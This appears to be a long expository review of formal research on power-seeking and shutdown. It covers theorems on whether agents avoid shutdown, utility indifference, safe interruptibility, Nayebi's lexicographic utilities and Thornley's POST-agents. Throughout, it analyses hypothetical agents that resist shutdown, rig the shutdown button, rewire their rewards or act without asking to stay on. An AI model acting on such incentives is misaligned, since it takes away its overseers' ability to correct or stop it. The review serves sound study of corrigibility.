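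But as *The Veto Variable* points out, even the extended theorems describe tendencies across many possible goals, not facts about any particular agent. The 99% is a probability about an actual machine only if every rearrangement of the rewards is equally likely to be its goal. Designers don't choose goals at random, although Turner and colleagues thought it might still be hard to find a reward function that doesn't reward seeking power.

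## Does the power-seeking result survive a different view of which goals machines will have?

Turner and colleagues give every rearrangement of the rewards equal weight. Other researchers kept the environment fixed and changed this assumption about goals. Some drew goals at random, some asked what holds for every reasonable way of drawing them, and others considered only the goals that training could have produced.

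### Desires drawn at random

In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that survival, resources, self-improvement and unchanged goals are useful for almost any purpose, and that the default outcome of creating a superintelligence is therefore existential catastrophe. Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), replies that something can be useful without being worth pursuing. Being a billionaire would help him achieve his goals, but he probably won't try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the money. He therefore asks what an agent would choose.

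Gallow assumes, for the sake of argument, that a superintelligent machine has desires and that we know nothing about them. He models these desires as a numerical value for each *world*, a complete way things could turn out. He draws the values at random under three conditions: every world has the same expected value, values above and below it are equally likely, and each world's value is independent of the others. A world includes what the machine did, so the machine can care about its own actions as well as their results.

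Under these conditions, an agent that faces a single decision is equally likely to prefer either of two options. The cleaning robot described earlier avoids shutdown for 75% of reward functions because it makes two decisions. It enters the corridor and then picks a room, so the corridor is worth as much as the best of the three rooms. If a faulty door sent it to a random room instead, the corridor would be worth only their average, and the robot would prefer shutdown for half of the reward functions. The tendency to avoid shutdown therefore comes from the later choice, not from the number of places where the robot could end up.

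With three or more options, some can be more likely than others to be the best. Gallow proves that each of n options has at least a 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ chance of being the best, which is 25% for three options. No option's chance can exceed 50%, because the best option must beat every rival, and each option has only a 50% chance of beating any particular one.

Within that range, he finds a bias towards options that leave less to chance. An option that could lead to many worlds is worth the average of their values. Averages are seldom very high or very low, so such an option is less likely to be the best or the worst. Suppose the values follow a bell curve, one option has a guaranteed result, and two others each lead to one of ten equally likely results. The guaranteed option is the best about 43% of the time, and each of the others about 28%.

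A second bias is towards keeping one's desires. Suppose the agent can stay as it is and then choose between two prizes, or adopt new desires that will make it take the first prize. It can get the better of two outcomes by staying as it is, but only one outcome is possible if it changes. If the values of these three outcomes come from the same distribution, the agent keeps its desires two-thirds of the time.

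Gallow's third bias favours options that lead to more choices later. Suppose an agent sees a different prize each day for ten days and must take exactly one. It takes the first prize only if it values that prize most, so it waits nine times in ten. If the nine later prizes are instead copies of one another and the agent values them equally, it waits only half the time.

None of these is a bias towards survival as such. In an example from Gallow, the preference for more choices later leads an agent to risk its life. The agent can stop at once and live, or play a round of Russian roulette and, if it survives, face the same choice again. With a limit of nine rounds, it has ten plans, and only one of them is to stop at once. If it commits to a plan in advance and is equally likely to favour any of the ten, it plays at least one round nine times in ten.

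Gallow also doubts that the biases point towards eliminating humanity. People's response would make the results of such a plan hard to predict, and a world without other deliberating agents might leave a machine with fewer decisions to make. Even if elimination were somewhat more likely than gardening, it could still be very unlikely. Similarly, someone asked to name a number up to a billion is more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but is unlikely to pick either.

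This weakens the general thesis but doesn't reverse it. The robot's 75% figure still holds, because being switched off removes all later choices. But the analysis includes no comparable figure for gathering resources or gaining control over people.

### What holds however the goals are drawn

Gallow's third condition, independence, is a strong assumption for someone who claims to know nothing about an agent's goals. Christian Tarsney drops it in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* His random agent maximises expected utility, and its utility function can come from any distribution that treats all outcomes alike, rules out no utility function in advance, and almost never makes the agent indifferent to everything. An instrumental goal is *weakly* convergent if, under every such distribution, the agent is at least as likely to choose the option that serves the goal as to choose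 the alternative. It is *strictly* convergent if the agent is more likely to choose that option, and *absolutely* convergent if the agent is certain to.

Tarsney measures power by the set of *lotteries* an agent can bring about, where a lottery is a list of outcomes with their probabilities. The table shows four ways one position can offer more than another.

| What the stronger position offers | How likely a random agent is to choose it | Convergence |
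| --- | --- | --- |
| Every lottery the weaker one offers, and more | More likely than not | Strict |
| Every lottery the weaker one offers, with room to shift the probabilities in any direction | Certain | Absolute |
| A relabelled copy of the weaker one's lotteries, and more | At least as likely as not | Weak |
| A relabelled copy, with room to shift the probabilities in any direction | More likely than not | Strict |

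The first row supports the claim about survival. A machine that stays on can usually do nothing, with the same outcomes as being off, so staying on removes no options. This also seems to solve the problem of how to count shutdown states. Suppose the cleaning robot can still switch itself off after entering the corridor, in any of nine arm positions. If it values the nine positions and the three rooms independently, it likes a room best 25% of the time. Otherwise, it is indifferent between switching off now and later. If it settles ties with a coin toss, it enters the corridor 62.5% of the time.

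But if switching off later is at all worse than switching off now, the robot switches off at once whenever it likes one of the nine positions best, and it enters the corridor only 25% of the time. In this model, even the smallest penalty for delay reverses the conclusion that the robot stays on.

Tarsney accepts that real choices rarely fit the first two rows, because almost every action closes off something. He then proves that no ranking by power can cover every case and still predict what a random agent will choose. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. In one position, the agent can rule out any one of them, leaving the other nine equally likely. In the other, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/4, leaving 1/12 for each of the rest.

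An agent that is happy with every outcome but one values the first position at 1 and the second at 11/12, so it chooses the first. An agent that cares about only one outcome values the first at 1/9 and the second at 1/4, so it chooses the second. Someone who knows nothing about the agent's goals can't say which kind of agent is more common, so the theorems don't show which of these two positions an agent is more likely to choose.

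Agents that could gain *absolute power*, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, are an exception, because no position can be worth more to them. Expected utility changes smoothly with the available lotteries, so almost absolute power is almost as attractive. The worrying conclusion therefore still holds for a machine with a good chance of near-total control, unless it expects to do very well anyway or would lose a lot by trying. For a machine among many powerful rivals, Tarsney thinks the theorems may predict little.

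An agent can have power in this sense without reducing anyone else's. Tarsney describes a group of friends so deferential that any of them could decide the toppings on a shared pizza, which gives each of them absolute power over the order.

### One agent and its permutations

Thorstad objects that we learn little about any particular agent by counting over possible goals. On the map with a shutdown state and two rooms, he gives an agent the values (3, 0, 0, 2, 2, 0, 1, 1). The first value is for shutdown, the second for the starting point, the next three for the left room and the last three for the right room. This agent shuts itself down. Swapping the first and last values gives (1, 0, 0, 2, 2, 0, 1, 3), and the agent goes into the right room. Swapping the 3 with the first 2 instead gives (2, 0, 0, 3, 2, 0, 1, 1), and the agent goes into the left room.

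Most rearrangements of the values an agent assigns to outcomes favour staying on, but the agent acts on the values it has. The rearrangements matter only if it could easily have ended up with one of them, for example after slightly different training. Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers would make him a robber, but he doesn't think he came close to having those values. Adding the options of blackmail at −150 and murder at −500 makes three quarters of the rearrangements favour a crime, but it doesn't make him more likely to commit one.

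This objection shows that what holds for most rearrangements may not hold for most machines, but it doesn't reverse the conclusion. The question becomes what training produces. Thorstad expects that even an imperfectly trained superintelligent agent would learn that disempowering humanity is worse than shutting down. The theorem isn't evidence for or against this, because it doesn't model training.

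### Agents that need not be optimal

Turner's thesis extended the theorems to agents that don't choose the best policy. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) describes the property that makes this possible. In the paper, a decision-making procedure takes in settings, such as a reward function, and produces a choice. The procedure is *retargetable* towards a set of outcomes if rearranging the settings can turn any choice outside the set into one within it.

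In a simplified version of Pac-Man, the game ends with a ghost, a cherry or an apple. If the three have different utilities, an agent that maximises utility avoids the ghost and stays alive under two thirds of the ways to rearrange those utilities among the outcomes, by the same kind of swap as before. The same holds for an agent that seeks the *lowest* utility, but not for one that always picks the ghost regardless of the utilities.

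So the result holds without assuming optimality, but it depends on what the settings can change. In the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player has five possible first moves, one of which is to climb down a ladder. Suppose the other four are fatal. An agent that chooses by where it will end up has far more outcomes available if it lives, so most reward functions send it down the ladder. The conclusion reverses for an agent that considers only the reward for the move itself. If the five rewards are all different, this agent climbs down under one-fifth of the ways to assign them to the moves and dies under the rest.

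How far a change of reward can redirect an agent also depends on the agent's ability. DQN, an early deep-learning system, never learns to leave the first room of the game, so no change of reward can send it elsewhere. A better algorithm can explore further and find a sword outside the first room as well as the key inside it. If its rewards lead it to stay with the key, swapping the rewards for the key and the sword makes it leave. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more impressive algorithms will generally be more retargetable, and predict that sufficiently advanced training will tend to produce agents that seek power.

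That prediction still assumes that designers are about as likely to specify one arrangement of rewards as another, and that rearranging the rewards rearranges the behaviour that training produces.

### Goals that fit the training

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, account for the effect of training by counting only *training-compatible* goals, meaning reward functions under which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal. In the game CoinRun, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so "reach the coin" and "reach the end" are both compatible goals. When tested with the coin elsewhere, the agent ignored it and went to the end.

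Suppose a trained robot arrives somewhere new, where it can shut down or enter any of n rooms and stay there. Its training did not constrain the rewards for these rooms or for shutdown, so swapping those rewards turns one goal compatible with its training into another. For each compatible goal that favours shutdown, there are therefore n others that favour staying on. At least n/(n + 1) of compatible goals thus avoid shutdown, which is again 75% with three rooms.

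The power-seeking result still holds for trained agents, but only under assumptions that Krakovna and Kramar want later work to relax. The agent must learn a goal, and that goal must be drawn uniformly at random from those compatible with its training. The new situation must not lead back to any state the agent visited in training, and shutdown must also be new to it. If designers shut the agent down during training, its behaviour there may limit how much it can value shutdown. Some swaps would then produce goals incompatible with its training, and the guarantee would no longer hold.

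The proof also assumes that no reward is negative. This matters because, in this model, shutdown gives its reward only once, while a room gives its reward at every step. Suppose there are three rooms, the discount factor is 0.99, and rewards are drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 1. Staying in a room is then worth 100 times the room's reward, so the robot shuts down only if the reward for shutdown is more than 100 times that of the best room. About one reward function in four million meets this condition.

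If we subtract 1 from every reward, so that rewards range from −1 to 0, the robot shuts down under about 98.5% of reward functions, because each step in a room is now a loss and shutdown ends the losses. The same subtraction would change nothing in the model of Turner and colleagues, where an agent keeps collecting the reward of the shutdown state forever. A designer may use negative rewards for an ordinary reason, such as giving a robot a small penalty for each step to make it hurry.

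The uniform draw is the hardest assumption to defend. Take the simplest case, in which exactly n/(n + 1) of compatible goals avoid shutdown, and suppose training is w times as likely to produce each goal that favours shutdown as each goal that doesn't. The share of trained agents that avoid shutdown is then n/(n + w). With three rooms (n = 3), a bias of 3 to 1 lowers this share from 75% to 50%, and a bias of 9 to 1 lowers it to 25%. Most agents still avoid shutdown as long as the bias is smaller than the number of rooms.

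With 99 rooms, the bias would have to exceed 99 to 1, but the bias can also grow with the number of rooms. If training leads the robot to value all rooms alike, a larger building gives it no more reason to stay on, just as a longer list of crimes doesn't make Thorstad more likely to be a criminal.

Turner came to doubt that a uniform draw resembles real training at all. He told Krakovna that he wished someone had raised such objections before he spent thousands of hours on optimal policies. His evidence came from a neural network that steers a mouse through mazes towards a piece of cheese. In training, the cheese always lay near the top right corner. Most reward functions that fit this training give arbitrary values to new mazes, so a uniform draw would rarely produce a mouse that heads for the top right or looks for cheese. The network did both, roughly as Turner had predicted by assuming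 that training strengthens motives connected with past rewards.

Turner still thought power-seeking reasonably likely in trained agents, but he objected to this way of arguing for it. Krakovna replied that the compatible set is meant to predict only a network's tendency to seek power, not everything it will do. She also expected that motives of the kind Turner described would lead to some power-seeking. That is plausible, but it is a separate conjecture that the count doesn't support, so for real trained systems the power-seeking result is a conjecture rather than a theorem.

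### An incentive without a distribution

*The Veto Variable* tries to avoid the problem by deriving the incentive for one agent at a time, with no distribution over goals. The agent's goal takes time to achieve and doesn't depend on human welfare. The agent treats this goal as settled and doesn't expect human intervention to correct the goal or its own mistakes. If intervention would set the goal back, the agent expects to achieve more when people are less likely to intervene, other things being equal. Suppose a project is worth 100 to the agent and an intervention would reduce that value by 40. A 10% chance of intervention lowers the project's expected value to 96, while a 5% chance lowers it only to 98. The argument is the same whatever the project is.

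This argument depends heavily on the condition about correction, but not on Gallow's random draw or the number of shutdown states. Suppose the agent believes that half of all interventions would catch an error that would otherwise lead to a loss of 100. The agent then loses 40 from an intervention but avoids an average loss of 50, so it is better off if people are more likely to intervene, even if it has no doubts about its goal. The incentive reverses once the agent expects more than 40% of interventions to catch such an error.

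The conclusion holds under its own conditions, though *The Veto Variable* describes the claim as nearly analytic, meaning that it almost follows from the definitions alone. The paper also concedes Gallow's point that showing which way an agent is pushed, but not how strongly, establishes an incentive without predicting what the agent will do. In the example, the agent gains 2 by halving the chance of intervention, so it leaves its overseers alone if it would lose 3 in the attempt.

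## Why do some proofs rule out a correctable agent while others construct one?

Many goals may give a machine some reason to avoid shutdown, but designers could try to write a goal that doesn't. Some researchers have proved that whole classes of such attempts fail, and others have proved that a particular design works. These proofs are compatible because they start from different premises, and a single premise often determines the result.

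### How much should shutdown be worth?

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, look for a utility function for a machine with a shutdown button. They set five criteria:

1. The machine shuts down if someone presses the button.
2. It doesn't try to stop people from pressing it.
3. It doesn't press the button itself or get someone else to do so.
4. Any machines it builds also obey shutdown commands.
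5. Otherwise it pursues its normal goal.

The simplest design gives the robot its normal utility while the shutdown button is unpressed, and a fixed utility *c* for shutting down once someone presses it. Suppose carrying on is worth 10 to the robot, and there is a 50% chance that someone will press the button. The robot can lower that chance to 10% or raise it to 90%, but either interference reduces the value of carrying on to 9.

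Leaving the button alone is worth 5 + 0.5*c*, lowering the chance that it is pressed is worth 8.1 + 0.1*c*, and raising that chance is worth 0.9 + 0.9*c*. The robot therefore tries to prevent shutdown if *c* is below 7.75, tries to cause it if *c* is above 10.25, and leaves the button alone in between. If the penalty for interfering is 0.01 instead of 1, the safe range shrinks to between about 9.98 and 10.00, and with no penalty, only a *c* of exactly 10 is safe. Soares and colleagues prove that setting *c* too low or too high always creates one of the two incentives. They also note that *c* has to be more exact as the penalty for manipulation shrinks.

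No fixed value stays right for long, because a robot that wins the lottery suddenly has more to gain by carrying on. *Utility indifference*, a technique that Stuart Armstrong proposed, replaces the fixed value with one that adjusts itself:

- If the button is unpressed, utility = U_N
- If someone has pressed it, utility = U_S + f(a)
- f(a) = E[U_N given no press, after a] − E[U_S given a press, after a]

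U_N is the robot's normal utility function, U_S is a utility function that rewards shutting down, and *a* is the robot's first action. The term f(a) compensates the robot for whatever it expects to lose if the button is pressed. After a press, the compensation is fixed, so the robot does what U_S ranks highest and shuts down. Before a press, the robot expects the same value whether or not the button will be pressed. In the example, the robot gets 10 if it leaves the button alone and 9 if it interferes to cause or prevent a press. Soares and colleagues prove that this robot won't give up any utility, however little, just to change the odds of a press.

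### What an indifferent machine still does wrong

That proof covers interference that lowers the robot's expected normal utility, but some interference raises it. Suppose U_N is 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. A robot that just watches the coin expects 5. It could instead build an arm that presses the button after tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so the expected normal utility *given no press* is 10. The compensation makes the pressed case worth 10 too, so the robot builds the arm. Soares and colleagues add that a robot that can't reach its own button might commit itself to doing something destructive after bad luck, so that people will press the button.

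The words "given no press" cause the problem. Suppose the compensation were instead what the robot would have earned after the same coin toss if nobody had pressed the button. After tails, that amount is 0, so the robot gains nothing from the arm. Soares and colleagues suggest a counterfactual fix of this general kind but leave the details to later work.

They think a second failure is harder to fix. For example, a robot might be writing software for heavy machinery on a building site. Software that ignores shutdown commands is slightly easier to write, which is worth 0.01 under U_N. If someone presses the button, the runaway machinery will do damage worth -1,000 under U_S. The robot writes that software anyway, because f(a) subtracts the expected value of U_S and so cancels the expected loss. The LessWrong article *utility indifference* describes a related version of the technique and attributes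 a flaw in it to the same subtraction, warning "never put a negative sign in front of a utility function".

The fourth and fifth criteria conflict here. A robot that behaves exactly like one pursuing its normal goal uses no resources to keep its creations obedient. But a robot that put obedience above everything else might use up its resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down. The five criteria don't specify how much weight to give obedience, so someone has to decide.

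### Two learning rules and one interruption

An agent that learns from experience also learns from being interrupted. Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong, in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), imagine a robot that can sort boxes indoors or earn more reward by fetching boxes from outside. When it rains, a person stops the robot and brings it in. The robot may learn that going outside yields little reward and stay indoors, even on dry days. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) counts their work among the ways to make learning agents that don't resist when people change the agents' actions.

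Whether the robot learns to avoid interruptions depends on one term in its learning rule. Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard rules that estimate the value of each action in each state. After every step they move the estimate towards a target:

- Q-learning: reward + γ × the value of the *best* next action
- Sarsa: reward + γ × the value of the next action *actually taken*

Suppose that at the warehouse door, going out is worth 10 and turning back is worth 2. Half the time, an overseer overrides the robot and makes it turn back. If we ignore discounting, Q-learning values walking to the door at 10, because going out is still the best next action. Sarsa values it at 6, because it averages over the actions the robot actually took, including the forced ones. If sorting boxes is worth 7, the Sarsa robot stops going to the door, while the Q-learning robot keeps going. Orseau and Armstrong repair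 Sarsa by using the action the robot would have chosen without the override, which brings the value back to 10. The guarantees for Q-learning and the repaired Sarsa both require that interruptions leave the robot enough opportunities to explore.

They also depend on how the modeller represents an interruption. Orseau and Armstrong treat it as a temporary change to the robot's own behaviour. If the modeller instead treats it as an event in the world, so that the robot tries to go out and somebody carries it back, going out really fails half the time. Q-learning then values going out at 6, and that robot also stays indoors.

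### One reward or five?

Aran Nayebi, in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, objects that indifference and interruptibility remove some incentives but don't make a machine honest or its creations obedient. He first proves a negative result about agents that maximise one discounted stream of reward. No such reward function can meet all five criteria across every environment with these features:

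- Switching off leads to a reward of 0 forever.
- A rewiring action permanently replaces the agent's rewards with a constant more than twice as large as any other reward.
- Some states that people regard as catastrophic give the agent a positive reward.

If the agent expects more than 0 from staying on, it doesn't switch off. If ordinary rewards are at most 1 per step and the discount factor γ is 0.9, the agent can get a total discounted reward of at most 10 by doing its task, but 25 by rewiring its reward to 2.5 per step. If a large enough reward is available only through a catastrophe, the agent chooses the catastrophe.

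Nayebi then constructs an agent with five utilities in strict order of priority. He calls the order *lexicographic*, as in a dictionary, where the second letter matters only if the first letters match. In practice he adds the utilities, with weights far enough apart to preserve this order. The weights below are one set that meets his conditions if the smallest possible penalty for side effects is 0.5.

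| What the utility rewards | Range | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Asking before acting | −1 or +1 | 100 |
| Keeping the off switch working | −1 to 0 | 60 |
| Telling the truth | −1 or +1 | 50 |
| Avoiding irreversible effects | −1 to 0 | 45 |
| Doing the task | −10 to 10 | 1 |

Acting without asking loses the robot 200 points. The most it could gain by doing so is 165 points (100 for truthfulness, 45 for side effects and 20 for the task), so it always asks. Similar comparisons show that it tells the truth and keeps its impact as low as possible. This result, Theorem 1, covers a single round and holds however often the human errs and whatever each side knows. Deference that comes from uncertainty is less robust because it depends on what the human's answer is worth, whereas this robot earns its points just for asking.

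The weighted total is still a single number, and in the version with many rounds the agent maximises the discounted sum of that number. So the negative result and the construction differ in what earns reward and which actions exist, not in whether one reward stream can be enough. The negative result fixes the reward for being off at 0 and includes a rewiring action that gives more reward than any other, while the construction rewards asking and has no such action. In the example, an honest round earns at most 160 points, so the robot would rewire itself if it could thereby receive 400 in that round and every later one.

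### What if the gaps or the overseer fail?

The first gap depends on the cap on the task score. If the task could really be worth anything from −150 to 150, the robot would act without asking whenever doing so raised its task score by more than 200. The gap between side effects and the task also needs a smallest possible penalty. Nayebi suggests measuring side effects as distances in a model's internal representation, but these distances can be arbitrarily small. With the weights above, the robot would then accept any penalty below about 0.44 for a large enough gain on the task.

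A true dictionary order would need no cap. Benavoli and colleagues argue that safety requires *non-Archimedean* utilities, which allow one consideration to outweigh any amount of another. But such an order would also make tiny differences decisive, so a robot would abandon its whole task to make its off switch one part in a billion more reliable, much like the robot that keeps rechecking its obedience.

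Even with the right gaps, a robot that asks for approval protects people only if they answer well. In Nayebi's counterexample, an action is worth −2, stopping it is worth −1, and the human approves everything, so the result is −2 even though the robot is perfectly corrigible. To guarantee that people don't lose on average, Nayebi adds two premises. *Vigilance* means the human refuses whenever, as far as she can tell, shutdown would be better. *Caution* means immediate shutdown does no harm on average.

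How vigilant people need to be in practice depends on the stakes. Suppose half of the robot's proposals would gain 10, the other half would lose 10, and the human approves all the good ones. She comes out ahead if she catches any of the bad ones. If the bad ones would lose 1,000, she has to catch 99% of them to break even.

Nayebi also allows for learned utilities that are slightly wrong. Suppose the robot's estimate of its total score is off by at most 0.1, and its plan falls 0.1 short of the best possible. With the weights above, the robot has at most about a 23% chance per round of acting without asking, lying or causing avoidable side effects. Errors five times as large make the bound useless. Most of the 23% comes from the narrow gap between side effects and the task, so a designer could lower the bound by widening that gap.

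### Why patience is a problem

Theorem 3 extends the guarantee to many rounds and to machines the robot creates, which inherit its utilities. It bounds the chance of failure and the gradual loss of human control, and gives conditions under which people benefit. But each safety margin must also outweigh anything that could happen in later rounds.

Nayebi finds that weights alone can achieve this only for discount factors γ below 1/2, or below 1/3 for the margin on side effects. The conditions are in fact stricter and rule out every discount factor of 1/9 or more, whereas designers of learning agents often use factors above 0.9. The margin on side effects is at most the weight on side effects, *w*, but it has to outweigh more than 8*w* × γ/(1 − γ), because three larger weights also count towards the later rounds. For patient agents, Nayebi suggests clipping rewards, but this doesn't help at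 a discount factor of 1/2 or more, because the margin is a difference between two rewards and clipping shrinks it too.

A different proof might do better, but some patient agents would still misbehave. Suppose the robot foresees that if it asks this time, the human will switch it off for good, after which it earns nothing. Asking truthfully earns 150 points now. Acting without asking, in a way that harms nothing and leaves the switch working, earns −50 now and lets the robot earn 150 in every later round. Leaving the task aside, in a long game the robot acts without asking once γ exceeds about 0.57. The reward for asking permission gives it a reason to stay on so that it can keep asking.

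The other parts of the theorem are also weaker than they look. The bound on failures grows quickly with the number of rounds, and with γ = 0.1 and ten rounds, it multiplies the errors by more than a billion. Nayebi represents the loss of control as a number from 0 to 1, and the theorem guarantees only that the chance of it passing 0.9 within 100 rounds is at most 99.6%. The guarantee of benefit requires the robot to achieve the maximum task value in every round and to make no errors. The last condition is partly an artefact of the proof, which allows that immediate shutdown might also have been worth the maximum.

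The same paper has another pair of opposite results, which differ in how far ahead the inspector looks. No procedure can decide, for every possible agent, whether it will ever violate corrigibility, because such a procedure would also solve the halting problem (deciding whether an arbitrary program ever stops). For a fixed number of steps, Nayebi gives an efficient test based on repeated simulation. But the test passes any agent whose estimated violation rate is below a quarter, so it can't establish that violations never happen.

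### Three theorems about preferences

Elliott Thornley's impossibility results rest on assumptions about preferences rather than on a particular reward function. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) describes the task of designing an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the button press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently.

The first theorem concerns an agent that can influence whether the button is pressed without giving anything up, and that doesn't mind doing so. Such an agent tries to prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers the button unpressed, and tries to get it pressed if it prefers that instead.

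The second theorem implies that a useful agent will usually have such a preference. Suppose an agent finds facts, and can find 0 to 5 of them in either a short life or a long one. If it is useful, it prefers more facts to fewer among lives of the same length. There are 36 ways to pair a short life with a long one. Under the theorem, the agent can lack a preference in at most six of these pairs, so it prefers one length of life to the other in at least 30.

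The third theorem takes the agent's patience into account. Suppose the agent would give up 50 facts today to find 101 tomorrow, and regards an extra day with no discoveries as worthless. It will then also give up 50 facts today to prevent a shutdown that would stop it from finding 101 tomorrow. More patient agents will give up more. Nayebi's robot has the same weakness, although it is rewarded for asking permission, while this agent's goal is to find facts.

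### Dropping completeness

The second and third theorems assume *completeness*, meaning that for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them. When the agent is exactly indifferent, even the slightest improvement to one option makes the agent prefer it. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) calls the required balance a "knife edge" and proposes giving up completeness.

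People's preferences are often incomplete. Someone may have no preference between pistachio and mint ice cream, and none between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, but still prefer mint with chips to mint without them. These preferences can't be represented by giving each flavour a single number, because pistachio's number would have to equal both the number for mint and the higher number for mint with chips.

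A *POST-agent* has preferences only between trajectories (whole courses of the agent's operation) of the same length. It may prefer five facts to four in a long trajectory, but no number of extra facts makes it prefer a long trajectory to a short one. Thornley defines preference by behaviour, so an agent with no preference between two trajectories chooses between them at random. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) train agents to do this in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*.

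Thornley argues that such an agent won't resist shutdown at random. He claims that a competent agent in the real world never chooses directly between a short life and a long one, because whatever it does, it assigns some probability to every length. He also assumes that an agent with no preference among options won't give anything up to shift the odds between them, just as someone who likes all the flavours on a prize wheel equally won't bribe the ice-cream seller to favour one. The agent therefore never gives anything up to change how long it is likely to run.

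The table shows his example, in which the agent wants only to make paperclips.

| | Paperclips if shut down early | Paperclips if shut down late | Expected total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Allow shutdown | 1 (90% likely) | 3 (10% likely) | 1.2 |
| Resist | 0 (10% likely) | 2 (90% likely) | 1.8 |

An agent that maximises expected paperclips resists shutdown. The POST-agent compares the options one column at a time. It allows shutdown because doing so yields one more paperclip in each column, even though it has been taught to value only paperclips.

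### Objections to agents without a preference

The argument assumes that resisting shutdown uses resources the agent could have put toward its goal. Thornley thinks it nearly always does, because it takes time or energy. He gives an exception in which the most convenient place for a paperclip factory happens to be on top of the shutdown button. Resistance of this kind is accidental, and designers could guard against it by providing several ways to shut the agent down.

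A more troubling exception arises if successful resistance would show the agent that it is powerful, so that it would expect 10 paperclips in the bottom right cell instead of 2. Allowing shutdown is then better in one column and worse in the other, so the rule does not determine which action to choose.

To be useful, a POST-agent needs a further rule for such cases. It might have to choose between earning its user $1 now and $3 later, where the second option pays nothing if shutdown comes early. Thornley therefore derives a stronger rule, under which the agent maximises expected utility but ignores how likely each length is. With equal scales, it adds each option's payoffs across the columns. The investment scores 0 + 3, which beats 1 + 1. But by the same rule, resisting scores 0 + 10 and allowing shutdown scores 1 + 3, so the agent resists, as it would whenever the bottom right cell (here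 10) exceeds 4.

Thornley expects such cases to matter little. An agent that wants evidence of its own power would get stronger evidence by surviving with hardly any effort. So in his more realistic version, it resists so feebly that its chance of early shutdown falls only from 90% to 89.99%. This result depends on the numbers he chooses, and a machine whose feeble resistance works well would be a counterexample. He also suggests that people can penalize resistance, for example by refusing to trade with agents that resist.

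Other critics doubt that incomplete preferences are stable. An agent with no preference between a long life with five paperclips and a short life could swap the first for the second, then swap the short life for a long one with four paperclips, ending up worse off than it started. John Wentworth and David Lorell have argued that incomplete preferences lead agents into strictly dominated strategies like this. Sami Petersen rejects the claim, offering theorems against it in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*. Thornley answers that the agent can make a plan and stick to it, refusing the second swap. Some philosophers think it irrational to let past choices matter in this way, but a designer only needs the behaviour to be possible. However, an agent that sticks to a plan may act from then on as if its preferences were complete, and the plan might include keeping people away from the button.

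### Which shutdown problem?

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) changes the problem. He asks whether these proofs support the claim that AI threatens humanity's survival, so he considers only cases where the agent's actions would lead to an existential catastrophe. In those cases, the agent must shut down on request and must not prevent such requests. He replaces the button with requests of any kind and drops the ban on causing shutdown, since a machine about to cause a catastrophe might do well to encourage its own shutdown.

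Requests matter because Thornley's first theorem assumes that the agent doesn't mind interfering with the button. Thorstad gives the example of his dog, which prefers to eat whatever it finds in the street but drops it when told to. A request can change an agent's choice because it is evidence that carrying on would be harmful, and because an agent that respects people's wishes will see a difference between interfering before a request and after one. Thornley doubts that training can instil a reliable aversion to interference, because an agent that has learned not to block a button may still build a decoy. Thorstad replies that designers need to train this specific aversion only if the agent would otherwise ignore an urgent warning.

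Thornley's theorem leaves that premise open, but Carey's example of a faulty robot shows that a machine with wrong beliefs can ignore such a warning. Thorstad's definition also counts an agent as safe if it resists shutdown only while its work is harmless, so someone has to recognise the catastrophic cases in time.

The definition also affects how we judge the performance that Thornley's solution gives up. Suppose a robot can collect 1 coin in a short run or 100 in a long one. An ordinary agent extends its run and collects 100, while one that chooses either length with equal probability averages 50.5. Thorstad calls such losses a "safety tax" and points out that they can be arbitrarily large. Under Thornley's definition, an agent shouldn't extend its own run, so it has to give up the extra coins to meet the second requirement. Under Thorstad's definition, giving them up is a waste unless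 the extra time would have led to a catastrophe.

Other researchers give up the third of Soares and colleagues' criteria and let the machine want to be shut down. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* describes an agent that gets negative rewards everywhere except in the shutdown state, so it shuts down as soon as it can. Such an agent is fairly safe but not very useful. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein and Robinson, 2024) treats the goal as a tripwire, since a machine that learns to escape human control uses that ability to switch itself off. Soares and colleagues had warned that such a machine might do harm so that people would shut it down, but Goldstein and Robinson argue that this problem is not so serious.

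Conitzer sketches an informal theorem that people never create a dangerous AI if they use a similar design, in which the AI sits in an inner sandbox and can press its shutdown button if it breaks out. The theorem assumes that every dangerous AI is preceded by a weaker one that can already break out, that capabilities don't jump past this warning stage, that the weaker AI presses the button, and that people don't continue development afterwards.

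*What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* uses another definition of a correctable agent, in which the agent pursues one goal until a button is pressed and a different goal afterwards. Shutting down is one possible second goal.

### Where each pair of proofs parts ways

| Negative result | Positive result | What they disagree about |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A fixed utility for shutdown leads the machine to prevent or cause it | Utility indifference removes the incentive to pay for interference | Whether the value of shutdown adjusts to what the machine expects to lose |
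| Sarsa learns to avoid interruptions | Q-learning doesn't | Whether the machine learns from the action it took or from the best one available |
| Nayebi's single reward stream fails | His five weighted utilities succeed in one round | Whether asking earns more than the task ever can, and whether the machine can rewire its rewards |
| Nobody can certify every agent forever | A test can check an agent for a fixed number of steps | How far ahead the guarantee must reach, and whether rare violations count |
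| Thornley's useful agents care how long they run | His POST-agents don't pay to change it | Whether the machine can compare every pair of options |
| Thornley's agents interfere with the button | Thorstad's agents may stop when someone asks | Whether a request changes what the machine believes or values |
| Soares and colleagues forbid seeking shutdown | Goldstein and Robinson make it the goal | Whether a machine that wants to be off counts as a success |

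## Does an agent that maximises reward tamper with it?

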